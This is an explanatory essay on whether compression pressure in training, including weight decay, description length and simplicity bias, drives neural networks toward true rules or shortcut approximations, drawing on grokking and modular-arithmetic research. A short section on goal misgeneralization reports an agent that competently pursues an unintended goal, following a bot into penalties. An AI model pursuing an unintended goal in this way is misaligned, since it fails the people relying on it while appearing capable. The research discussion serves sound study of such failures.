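# Does compression pressure lead neural networks to true rules or to brittle approximations?

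## Rules, approximations and compression in neural networks

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. Usually many settings of the weights match the examples equally well but give different outputs for inputs not among the examples. Most training methods favor simple or small solutions, by design or as a side effect, and this pressure partly determines which setting training reaches. Researchers disagree about whether it leads to the rule that generated the examples or to a simpler approximation that fails on new kinds of input.

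Addition modulo 97 shows the alternatives on a small scale. The inputs are two whole numbers between 0 and 96, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs. Suppose a network trains on a fifth of them, 1,882 pairs, and then has to give the answers for the rest.

The network could store the 1,882 answers in a lookup table. This is a memorizing solution, meaning that it keeps training examples one by one, and it can only guess at any other sum, with a 1 in 97 chance of being right. The network could also learn part of the structure. Since a + b equals b + a, a table that ignores the order of the two numbers also covers the mirror image of every stored sum without extra entries. This gives it the answers to about a fifth of the sums outside the training set. Or the network could add the numbers, take the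 remainder, and get every sum right.

Only this last solution is a rule, meaning a computation that gives the right answer on every input in the intended domain, including inputs unlike the training data. Both versions of the table are approximations, meaning they fit the training data well but differ from the rule on some inputs in the domain. Networks can implement rules exactly. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on several formal languages and on addition, and proved that they are perfectly accurate on any input sequence.

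Networks also learn partial patterns in practice. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a small network on a fifth of the addition table, and for thousands of steps its accuracy on the held-out sums was about 19.9%. Chance is about 1%, although they describe the network's accuracy as near chance. The more likely explanation is the network's design, which adds the internal codes for a and b together before any further processing, so that a + b and b + a become the same input. Once such a network has memorized its training sums, it also answers the reversed versions correctly, and those should make up about 19.8% of the held-out sums.

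### Counting the bits

The solutions differ greatly in size. Each answer is one of 97 possibilities and takes log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, so the full table of 9,409 entries takes roughly 62,000 bits. Because the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, the table can be reduced to 4,753 entries, or about 31,000 bits. A program for the rule takes a few hundred bits. For example, the Python line `def f(a,b): return (a+b)%97` has 27 characters, which is 216 bits at eight bits each.

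The program is also the same length however many sums it has to cover. A table for the 1,882 training sums needs about 12,400 bits, but a table for 20 sums needs only 132 and is shorter than the program. The crossover, the amount of data at which the preferred solution changes from the table to the program, is 33 sums.

Statisticians have turned this kind of counting into a general method, the minimum description length principle (MDL). Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace it to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen and sum it up as the idea that the shortest description of a set of data provides the best explanation of it. The simplest version imagines a sender and a receiver who both have the list of questions. The sender has to transmit the answers in as few bits as possible, and does so by sending a model first and then whatever the receiver still needs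 to recover the answers exactly. The description length is the total:

description length = L(H) + L(D | H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to encode the data D using H. MDL chooses the model with the smallest total, so a more complicated model is chosen only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model's description. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a pattern that recurs in the data can be encoded once in the model instead of repeatedly in the data code.

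Networks already minimize the data part in training. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely outcomes and long ones to unlikely outcomes. If a model assigns probability p to an outcome, encoding that outcome takes roughly log₂(1/p) bits, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. A network for modular addition outputs a probability for each of the 97 answers, and the standard training objective, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. Added up over the examples, in base 2, this loss equals L(D | H). Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) build their method on this identity in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. Each answer takes 6.6 bits to encode if the network spreads its probability evenly, but only 0.015 bits if it puts 99%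 on the right answer, which brings the total for all 1,882 training answers to about 27 bits.

Cross-entropy does not include L(H), the model part of the description length. The lookup table and the rule can both bring the data part close to zero, and the 12,000-bit difference between their model parts does not affect the loss. If training favors one over the other, something besides the fit to the data must be the cause.

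The Kolmogorov complexity of an object or function is the length of the shortest program that produces or computes it, which is the theoretical limit on how short a model of it can be. No algorithm can compute this length in general. Suppose a million-bit program could compute the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above two million bits. That string would have a program of little more than a million bits, which contradicts its complexity. Any working program still gives an upper bound, because the complexity cannot exceed that program's length.

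The number also depends on the programming language. One general-purpose language can run another's programs through an interpreter, so an object's complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. This constant hardly matters for a large object, but it matters a lot for a rule of 216 bits, because the Python line is short only thanks to Python's built-in numerals and remainder operation. In the usual experiments, a network starts with neither. It receives 97 arbitrary symbols and has to learn which symbol stands for which number. Specifying this assignment takes up to 505 bits, which raises the rule's description length to about 700 bits and moves the crossover from 33 sums to about 110.

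In a neural network, the architecture and training method play the role that the programming language plays in Kolmogorov complexity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, therefore define a model's complexity relative to the learning algorithm, whose built-in assumptions can make some functions simple and others complex. Goldberg and colleagues stress that Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on running time. A network of fixed size, however, performs a limited amount of computation on each input.

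### Where the pressure comes from

The most explicit source of pressure in ordinary training is weight decay, a method that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Its target is the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights: square each weight, add up the squares and take the square root. In the formulation of Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, training minimizes

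cross-entropy + α · ½‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ for their norm and α for the strength of the decay. The two terms pull in opposite directions. Once a network answers every training example correctly, larger weights make its answers more confident and lower the cross-entropy further, while the penalty grows with the square of the norm. Training settles where the two forces balance. With settings common in experiments on modular arithmetic (a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1), decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, so a weight that contributes nothing to the fit loses half its size in about 700 steps.

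Limited capacity is a blunter pressure, because a network with few weights has no room for a large table. On modular addition, this limit rarely constrains the network. A network with 400,000 weights at 32 bits each can hold 12.8 million bits, about 200 times the size of the full table. Capacity matters more in experiments where the network can grow. Abudy and colleagues ran searches of this kind and capped their networks at three times the size of a known perfect solution. They count the cap as a form of regularization, the general name for measures against overfitting.

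Numerical precision also limits what a network can store. A single weight with unlimited digits could in principle encode an entire dataset, but computers keep only finitely many digits, so the weights take values from a discrete set. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a code of finite length can describe such weights. Coarser precision leaves fewer bits for memorization.

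The number of weights is nonetheless a poor guide to how much information a trained network holds. According to Grünwald and Roos, each parameter of a well-behaved statistical model adds about ½ log₂ n bits to the description length, where n is the number of data points. For 400,000 weights and 1,882 examples, that formula gives more than two million bits, far more than the answers themselves take up, yet networks of this size can generalize from such data. The formula's conditions do not hold for large neural networks. Yang and colleagues say it is still debated whether reasoning from short descriptions applies to these networks at all.

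The least visible source of compression pressure is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Among the many solutions that fit the data, it tends to find simple functions even without an explicit penalty on complexity. Marty and colleagues regard this simplicity bias as well documented and propose that description length is the right way to measure it. Their proposal is a hypothesis about what gradient descent happens to do, since nobody designed it to minimize description length.

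### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) describe a network that kept changing long after it had fitted its training data. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on tables of arithmetic modulo 97 and on similar operations. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, and received each number as an abstract symbol that didn't indicate order or size. The best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of all the equations for training. Accuracy on the training half came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little until step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step one million. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

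The network's loss on the held-out equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. The run used no weight decay, so grokking can happen without it. But in a comparison of training methods on the composition of permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, relative to most of the alternatives. Random noise in the updates also helped.

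The delay before generalization depends strongly on the amount of training data. On the permutation task, with 25 to 30% of the table in the training set, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose closer together in time. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps even when trained on 95% of the table, and it did little more than memorize the training examples.

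Manir and Rupa saw the same pattern on addition, this time with weight decay. Their network fitted its training sums by step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the held-out sums at step 33,000. Across five runs that differed only in their random seed, the delay between fitting and generalizing ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one run did not generalize within 400,000. The effect is usually weaker outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, under a slightly non-standard setup.

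### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

Held-out sums come from the same table as the training sums, but an approximation can do more damage out of distribution, on inputs from a different source or range than the training data. If a model becomes incompetent on those inputs, that is a capability failure, whereas staying competent but pursuing an unintended goal is goal misgeneralization.

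*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) formalized the distinction for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. Under its definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal when it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment but its behavior still looks more like the pursuit of some reward than the output of an unoptimized routine.

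*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two ways. It had learned to visit colored spheres in an order that changed each episode, alongside an expert bot that followed the correct order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered competently around the obstacles but followed the bot from one penalty to the next, which was goal misgeneralization. In training, following the bot had worked just as well as seeking the rewarded order. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the information to tell the two goals apart.

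Competence made the outcome worse in that case. The agent ended well below zero, while an agent that did nothing would usually have scored zero or one. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting; otherwise they count the failure as a capability failure. Their definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally, only that its behavior amount to performing some other task well.

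### Three views of the pressure

Varma and colleagues argue that compression pressure favors the true rule once there is enough data, because the rule then produces equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm than memorization does. Marty and colleagues argue that compression selects the simplest approximation adequate for the data at hand. That approximation may be a shortcut, which relies on a feature that is easy to use and correlates with the right answer in training, but not everywhere. Abudy and colleagues deny that ordinary training minimizes description length, because weight decay only penalizes large weights, and a small weight with many digits can still carry a lot of information.

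## The view that compression favors the true rule

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that networks are biased toward simple solutions, and that this bias favors the true rule once there is enough data. Memorizing the data, as in a lookup table, becomes more complex as the data grows, while the complexity of the general solution stays constant. The same bias therefore leads to memorization when there is little data and to the rule when there is enough to make the rule simpler.

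The argument would also explain why networks large enough to memorize random answers still generalize from real ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that, with enough data, generalizing takes smaller weights than memorizing, so weight decay favors it even when both fit the training examples perfectly.

The rule's advantage is easy to calculate in bits, but weight decay penalizes the weight norm. The argument therefore applies to ordinary training only if the rule also requires a smaller weight norm. Varma and colleagues developed their theory of circuit efficiency to explain why it should.

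### Circuit efficiency

In this theory, a circuit is any mechanism inside a network that takes an input and gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. The network adds up the logits from its circuits and converts the totals into probabilities. The theory considers memorizing circuits, which are right only on the training examples, and generalizing circuits, which are right on other inputs too. One network can contain both kinds.

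Larger logits lower the loss even when the network already gets every training answer right. Suppose there are 113 possible answers, and the right one has a logit of 10 while all others have 0. The right answer gets a probability of 99.5%, and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.005. Doubling the logits cuts the loss to about 0.0000002 but normally requires larger weights.

A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. Strengthening an efficient circuit lowers the loss a lot and adds little to the weight penalty, so efficient circuits should end up stronger than inefficient ones when the pressure to lower the loss balances the pressure to lower the penalty.

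Grokking then requires that the task have both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, that the generalizing circuit be more efficient, and that training build it more slowly. The network therefore memorizes first. The loss can still fall if weight norm moves from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one, and accuracy on new inputs rises once enough has moved.

Varma and colleagues tested whether these ingredients are enough in a simulation that replaced real circuits with two fixed lookup tables. One table had the right answer for every input, while the other had right answers only for the training examples and confident wrong answers for everything else. Gradient descent controlled only how strongly each table contributed to the output. The memorizing table needed twice the weight norm to produce logits of the same size, but its starting values let it grow much faster.

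The simulation reproduced grokking. The generalizing table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then displaced the other table. When the researchers made the generalizing table less efficient than the other, it never grew. When they let both tables grow at the same speed, the loss on new inputs fell at the same time as the training loss.

A short calculation shows how large the advantage should be. Let w be the strength of a circuit's output and P the weight norm that the circuit needs at strength 1. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so strength w needs a norm of w^(1/κ) · P. With G for the generalizing circuit and M for the memorizing one, the weight penalty is proportional to

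w_G^(2/κ) · P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) · P_M²

Both circuits give correct answers on the training examples, so the fit depends only on the sum w_G + w_M, and training can divide that sum in whatever way minimizes the loss. If κ is 2 or more, the loss is lowest when the more efficient circuit gets the whole sum. If κ is below 2, the loss is lowest for a mixture in which each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). The simulation used κ = 1.2, P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, for which the formula gives a generalizing circuit eight times as strong as the memorizing one.

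### The algorithm inside a grokked network

The theory assumes that real networks contain generalizing circuits. Nanda and colleagues found one in a one-layer transformer that they trained, with weight decay, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network fitted the training sums early and generalized after around 10,000 steps. The researchers then reverse engineered its weights to work out how it computes its answers.

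The network treats addition as rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. Turning the pointer by a marks and then by b marks leaves it at the mark for a + b modulo 113, because a full turn changes nothing. The network in effect uses several dials, on which one unit corresponds to turns of different sizes. On dial k, the number a corresponds to the angle w_k · a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps:

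1. The input layer converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles on each dial.
2. The middle layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If x and y are the angles of a and b on a dial, the identities are cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w_k(a+b−c)) on each dial and adds up the results.

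The cosine for the right answer is 1 on every dial. A single dial would barely separate it from the alternatives, since the best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

The network might contain wave patterns in its weights without relying on them, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the effect. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The network therefore gets its answers from this algorithm, and the rest of its output slightly harms its performance.

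They also used the algorithm to follow training. In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized the training sums without using the five frequencies. From then until about step 9,400, its accuracy on held-out sums barely changed, but the rotation circuit was already forming and the weights were shrinking. In the next 4,600 steps, the memorized answers disappeared, the weights shrank sharply and the held-out loss suddenly fell. This order agrees with the theory, which requires a generalizing circuit to grow slowly and then replace one that needs larger weights.

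The weight norm also drops in other experiments. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorizing and generalizing. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, and the faster it fell, the sooner the run generalized. But *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports grokking without weight decay and with rising norms.

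Nanda and colleagues varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of data used for training, and every network that generalized under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

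*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks reduce multiplication modulo a prime to addition. Every nonzero remainder is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which leaves the remainder 5. Earlier analyses missed this structure because they used a mathematical tool suited to addition.

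According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks without attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different input positions, can also learn modular addition by algorithms that do not use these identities. Like the rotation circuit, these algorithms are rules only for a fixed set of numbers. The rotation circuit has an angle for each of its 113 symbols, and training gives it no way to handle any other number.

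### The critical dataset size

A generalizing circuit is not necessarily the more efficient one, but Varma and colleagues argue that it becomes so as the training set grows. They consider adding a single example. If the trained network already gets the example right, the same weights still work and efficiency stays the same. If the network gets it wrong, the weights have to change to fit it, which increases their norm. Adding an example can't make the trained solution more efficient on average, because a more efficient solution would also have been the better choice for the smaller training set.

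The efficiency of a generalizing circuit should therefore stay constant as the training set grows, while the efficiency of a memorizing circuit should fall with almost every added example. Memorizing is presumably more efficient when the training set is tiny, for example fewer than five examples. The crossover comes at some larger size, called the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are equally efficient as measured by weight norm. If a task has few possible inputs, even a training set of every possible input may be smaller than this.

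To test the claim about efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They produced pure memorizers by training on random answers, which left no rule to learn. For pure generalizers, they trained on large parts of the addition table modulo 113 and checked that more than 95% of the logits' size came from the trigonometric algorithm. They then varied the random seed, weight decay and amount of data. For logits of a given size, memorizers needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store, while generalizers needed the same norm whatever the size of the training set.

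Efficiency still varied a good deal among networks of the same kind, and at the extremes some memorizers were more efficient than some generalizers. The researchers suspect that different random starting points lead to different versions of each circuit, such as rotation circuits with different frequencies. The critical size would then vary from run to run.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory also predicted behavior that nobody had reported. If efficiency decides which circuit survives, a network that has found the rule should go back to memorizing when it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose old abilities when they train on new material, ungrokking should occur even when researchers only remove examples.

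In one experiment, networks trained first on the complete addition table and then on small subsets of it. Accuracy on the removed sums stayed high when the subset was large enough and fell almost to zero when it was too small, with a sharp transition in between. With around 800 to 1,000 examples remaining, some networks settled at about 70% accuracy on the removed sums. Accuracy on the remaining sums stayed at 100% throughout. The networks had already seen the right answers to the removed sums and had a circuit that computed them, so the loss of accuracy is hard to explain as a failure to find the rule.

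The strength of weight decay should not affect where this transition occurs. Stronger decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so their relative efficiency stays the same, although the change from one to the other may happen faster. This prediction also held in the experiment, where the curves for different decay strengths overlapped almost perfectly. Ungrokking also appeared on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, and on most of them the transition again did not depend on decay strength.

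Near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, training might keep a mixture of both. Accuracy on new inputs would then rise late, as in grokking, but stop partway. The researchers looked for this pattern, called semi-grokking, by training 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly ended with partial accuracy on held-out sums, which settled at 83% in the paper's example.

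Many other runs stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of steps before they generalized fully. One network trained on 1,532 sums stayed near 55% for ten million steps and then rose to 100% just as its weight norm suddenly dropped, which suggests that the network had developed a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more time.

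Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does. The theory allows a mixture but doesn't require one, and in the simple model above a mixture occurs only if κ is below 2. A transformer passes its input through more than two weight matrices in succession, which would suggest a larger κ and therefore no mixture. The model probably describes these networks only loosely.

The critical size also varies with how a network is trained. In one case, networks trained from scratch needed around 2,000 examples to reach about 70% accuracy, more than twice as many as networks needed after ungrokking. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits gradient descent finds.

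Both figures are far above the roughly 120 sums at which a lookup table for addition modulo 113 becomes longer, in bits, than a program that contains the rule and the assignment of symbols to numbers. On this task, networks needed roughly seven to seventeen times as much data to favor the rule as a count of bits would suggest. Weight norm and length in bits need not agree, although Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that they are closely related at the optimum for one special class of transformers.

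Short training runs can make the threshold look higher than it is. Singh and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 25% or less of a similar table for at most 30,000 steps, saw no grokking, and concluded that generalization is impossible below that point. But Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 sums, only 12% of its table, and it generalized after about 18 million steps.

Training time may also explain a result that seems to contradict the prediction about weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 53, which has only 2,809 possible sums, none generalized at their usual weight decay of 1, but networks did generalize at 5. They speculate that such a small table is easy to memorize, so only stronger decay favors the rule. According to the theory of circuit efficiency, networks should also generalize with the weaker decay, but more slowly. A main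 training run in that study lasted 40,000 steps, too few to tell the two explanations apart.

### Training on false answers

A stricter test uses training data that contradicts the rule. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on half of the addition table modulo 97 (4,704 sums), with 35% of the answers replaced by random numbers. Most of their experiments used a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons. A network that follows the rule matches only about 65% of these training answers, while one that memorizes can match all of them.

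Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all of the false answers in its training set and also got nearly all of the held-out sums right. With weight decay set to 5, it reproduced only some of the false answers. At 15, its accuracy on the training set leveled off near 65%, while its accuracy on held-out sums was 100%. For the training sums with false answers, it gave the true answers, which it had never seen.

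The rule still saves bits overall when a third of the data contradicts it. Suppose a code puts 65% of the probability on the rule's answer and spreads the rest evenly over the other 96 answers. A true answer then takes 0.6 bits and a false one 8.1, for an average of about 3.2 bits, compared with 6.6 without the rule. Over 4,704 sums this saves almost 16,000 bits, and encoding the rule takes only about 700.

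Doshi and colleagues also identified which neurons memorized the false answers. The known solution to modular addition uses weights that rise and fall in regular waves, so they measured how wavelike each neuron's weights were. In the network trained without weight decay, the neurons fell into two groups. Removing the least wavelike neurons one by one lowered accuracy on the false answers but left accuracy on held-out sums high. Removing the most wavelike neurons first had the opposite effect. Under strong weight decay, the irregular neurons almost vanished and wavelike ones took their place.

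The network still memorized everything and did not generalize if too many answers were false or the training set was too small. With weight decay set to 20, it first learned the rule, then lost it as its weights shrank toward zero and its accuracy fell to chance. Transformers and three-layer networks also generalized better with more weight decay, and they ignored all the false answers only when trained with it.

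In these experiments, stronger weight decay let networks generalize from less data, which conflicts with the idea that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay. But networks with weaker decay may only have needed more time, since most runs stopped after 2,000 steps. Doshi and colleagues also trained their networks on squared error, which stops rewarding larger outputs once they match their targets, whereas the theory of circuit efficiency assumes cross-entropy loss.

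### Networks with random weights

With plenty of data, networks corrected some of the false answers even without weight decay or any other explicit regularization, so such regularization cannot be the only source of the preference for simple solutions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found another source in the networks themselves, present before any training.

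The researchers studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible input combinations, and so 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost all are complicated, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's Kolmogorov complexity by how well a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 outputs.

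The probability that a randomly drawn network computed a particular function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the function's complexity. Complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but this drop in probability almost exactly offsets their greater number, so the networks computed simple functions about as often as complicated ones.

Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of this bias toward simple functions to test whether it matters for learning. In networks with one common type of neuron, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They trained networks with strong and weak biases on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them, then tested the networks on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Networks with the strong bias made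 far fewer errors than those with the weak bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated.

Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complicated ones. In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, wider initial weights also led to more errors on new images.

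Because the researchers varied the bias toward simplicity directly, their results are good evidence that it helps networks generalize. They are weaker evidence that it leads networks to the true function, because the function that training most often produced in the strongly biased networks was typically simpler than the target. A bias toward simplicity can therefore cause a network to miss the true rule when a simpler function also fits the training data.

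### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar effect, which adds to that of weight decay. Their explanation also considers only the weight norm, although a network faces other constraints, such as the limited capacity of its intermediate layers and interference between circuits. It does not explain why generalizing circuits develop slowly or why the delay before generalization grows so steeply as the training set shrinks.

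The researchers' measurements are also incomplete, because nobody has worked out how the memorizing circuit works. When a network contains both circuits, they attribute to memorization whatever the trigonometric algorithm does not account for, which probably overstates the strength of the generalizing circuit.

Nanda and colleagues describe their explanation of grokking as speculation supported by suggestive evidence. Their analysis of one small network took much manual work, and their measures of progress apply only to that kind of network and task. The measures show that the rotation circuit forms before accuracy improves, but they do not predict when accuracy will improve. Doshi and colleagues also worked with networks whose solution mathematicians can write down exactly, and they do not settle how training arrives at it.

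Mingard and colleagues try to explain why large networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. They expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that training adds to the initial bias toward simplicity. They also note that too strong a bias toward simplicity would make complicated functions hard to learn.

The theory of circuit efficiency applies most directly to tasks with two clearly separate kinds of solution, one that is learned quickly but needs a large weight norm and one that is learned slowly but needs only a small one. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation of the sudden improvement depends on the absence of circuits between these two. They expect realistic tasks to be different. Predicting text, for example, draws on spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and the circuits involved probably vary widely in learning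 speed and efficiency. Where intermediate circuits exist, the one that fits the training data with the smallest weight norm need not be the true rule.

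## The view that compression favors the cheapest adequate approximation

The rule for modular addition predicts every answer and has a short description, so it compresses the data better than a lookup table once there are enough examples. Most tasks have more alternatives. For example, photographs of water birds usually show water, so a model that uses only the background labels most of them correctly. Marty and colleagues argue that an ideal compressor would often select such a model, because with limited data a more accurate one may not save enough bits to offset its longer description.

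In the strongest version of this view, the approximation is the best explanation of the data by the standard of MDL itself, so neither a better optimizer nor stronger pressure toward simplicity would lead to the rule. Training would lead to the rule only if the data or the network's simplicity bias were different.

### Model bits and label bits

Labels may be partly random, and even the best possible predictor then needs some bits to encode them. That amount is the same for every model, so Marty and colleagues leave it out and compare the rest:

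total cost = L(p) + N · D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits that describe model p, and N is the number of training labels. D(p) is the average number of excess bits that p needs per label, compared with the best predictor. The model's bits are a one-time cost, while the excess bits recur with every label. If model 1 is shorter and model 2 is more accurate, their totals are equal when

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

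Encoding the model and data together takes fewer bits with the more accurate model than with the shorter one only above this crossover. The theory of circuit efficiency has a similar threshold, the critical dataset size, but it is based on weight norms instead of bits.

With three models, the choice can change twice. In an invented example, the bird photographs come from several nature reserves, and staff at some reserves consistently mislabel certain species. A shortcut that reads the background takes 100 bits and has 0.05 excess bits per label. The rule, which identifies the bird, takes 2,000 bits and has 0.01 excess bits per label, because it gives the right answer even where the label is wrong. The third model also identifies the reserve from small cues in the image and reproduces that reserve's mistakes. It takes 20,000 bits and has no excess.

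| Training labels | Shortcut | Rule | Model with reserve cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 bits | 2,100 bits | 20,000 bits |
| 200,000 | 10,100 bits | 4,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| 5,000,000 | 250,100 bits | 52,000 bits | 20,000 bits |

The shortcut and the rule have the same total at 1,900 / 0.04 = 47,500 labels. The rule and the model with reserve cues have the same total at 18,000 / 0.01 = 1,800,000 labels. The rule has the lowest total only between these two dataset sizes.

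More data therefore helps at first, because the shortcut's errors add up while the rule's description stays the same length. Past the upper crossover, more data does harm, because the rule's small excess has also added up and now exceeds the length of a description of every reserve's habits. The model that describes those habits fits the training data best, but its cues may be missing or misleading at a new reserve. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes protect a robust solution.

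There may also be no such window. If the shortcut predicts the training labels as well as the rule does, no amount of data makes up for the rule's extra length. If the rule in the example took more than 16,020 bits, the model with the shortest total description would change directly from the shortcut to the one with reserve cues, at 398,000 labels.

The same arithmetic applies to rare inputs. Suppose that handling one unusual case correctly takes 1,000 extra bits in the model, that the case makes up one input in a thousand, and that a correct prediction saves 5 bits each time. The average saving is 0.005 bits per label, so the addition reduces the total description length only after 200,000 labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that structure learned on rare inputs contributes proportionally little to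 expected generalization. The total description length does not depend on how much harm an error would do outside training.

### Prequential coding

To apply the formula to real networks, researchers need to measure L(p), and counting the bits needed to store the weights gives absurdly large values. Blier and Ollivier (2018) illustrate this in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* with 60,000 labels from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Encoding the labels without a model, with equal probability for each of the ten digits, takes 199,000 bits. Storing the weights of a trained network at 32 bits each takes more than 8.6 million bits.

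Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and the receiver both have the images, and they agree in advance on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. They then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender encodes a first small block of labels without a trained model.
2. Both sides train identical networks on those labels.
3. The sender encodes the next block using the network's predictions, which takes few bits if the predictions are good.
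4. Both sides retrain on all the labels so far, and repeat the process until none are left.

At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can reconstruct the trained network. Blier and Ollivier compressed the MNIST labels this way to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original length, with a network that classified 99.5% of new images correctly.

This total covers the labels and the model together. To isolate the model, Marty and colleagues subtract the bits that the fully trained network would have needed for the same labels. Suppose a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 labels, 0.3 for the next 900 and 0.05 for the 9,000 after that, where it levels off. The total is 820 bits. The final network would have needed 500, so the model accounts for the other 320. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

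Yang and colleagues have since proved that a closely related quantity is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. They measure that length relative to the weights that the same training procedure tends to produce. The proof requires a condition that fails if the network underfits, or if it memorizes so strongly that its weights practically identify the training labels. Prequential estimates are therefore better justified for features with some structure than for memorizing solutions.

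### Digits, colors and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their account on a task in which they could set the cost and accuracy of each feature. A network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Every image belonged to one of two environments and could carry three features:

- The shape of the digit determined the label, but the researchers could flip a share of the labels at random to make shape less predictive.
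- The digit was red or green. Red meant 5 or more in one environment and less than 5 in the other. Color alone was useless if the environments were equally common, but it became predictive if one of them dominated.
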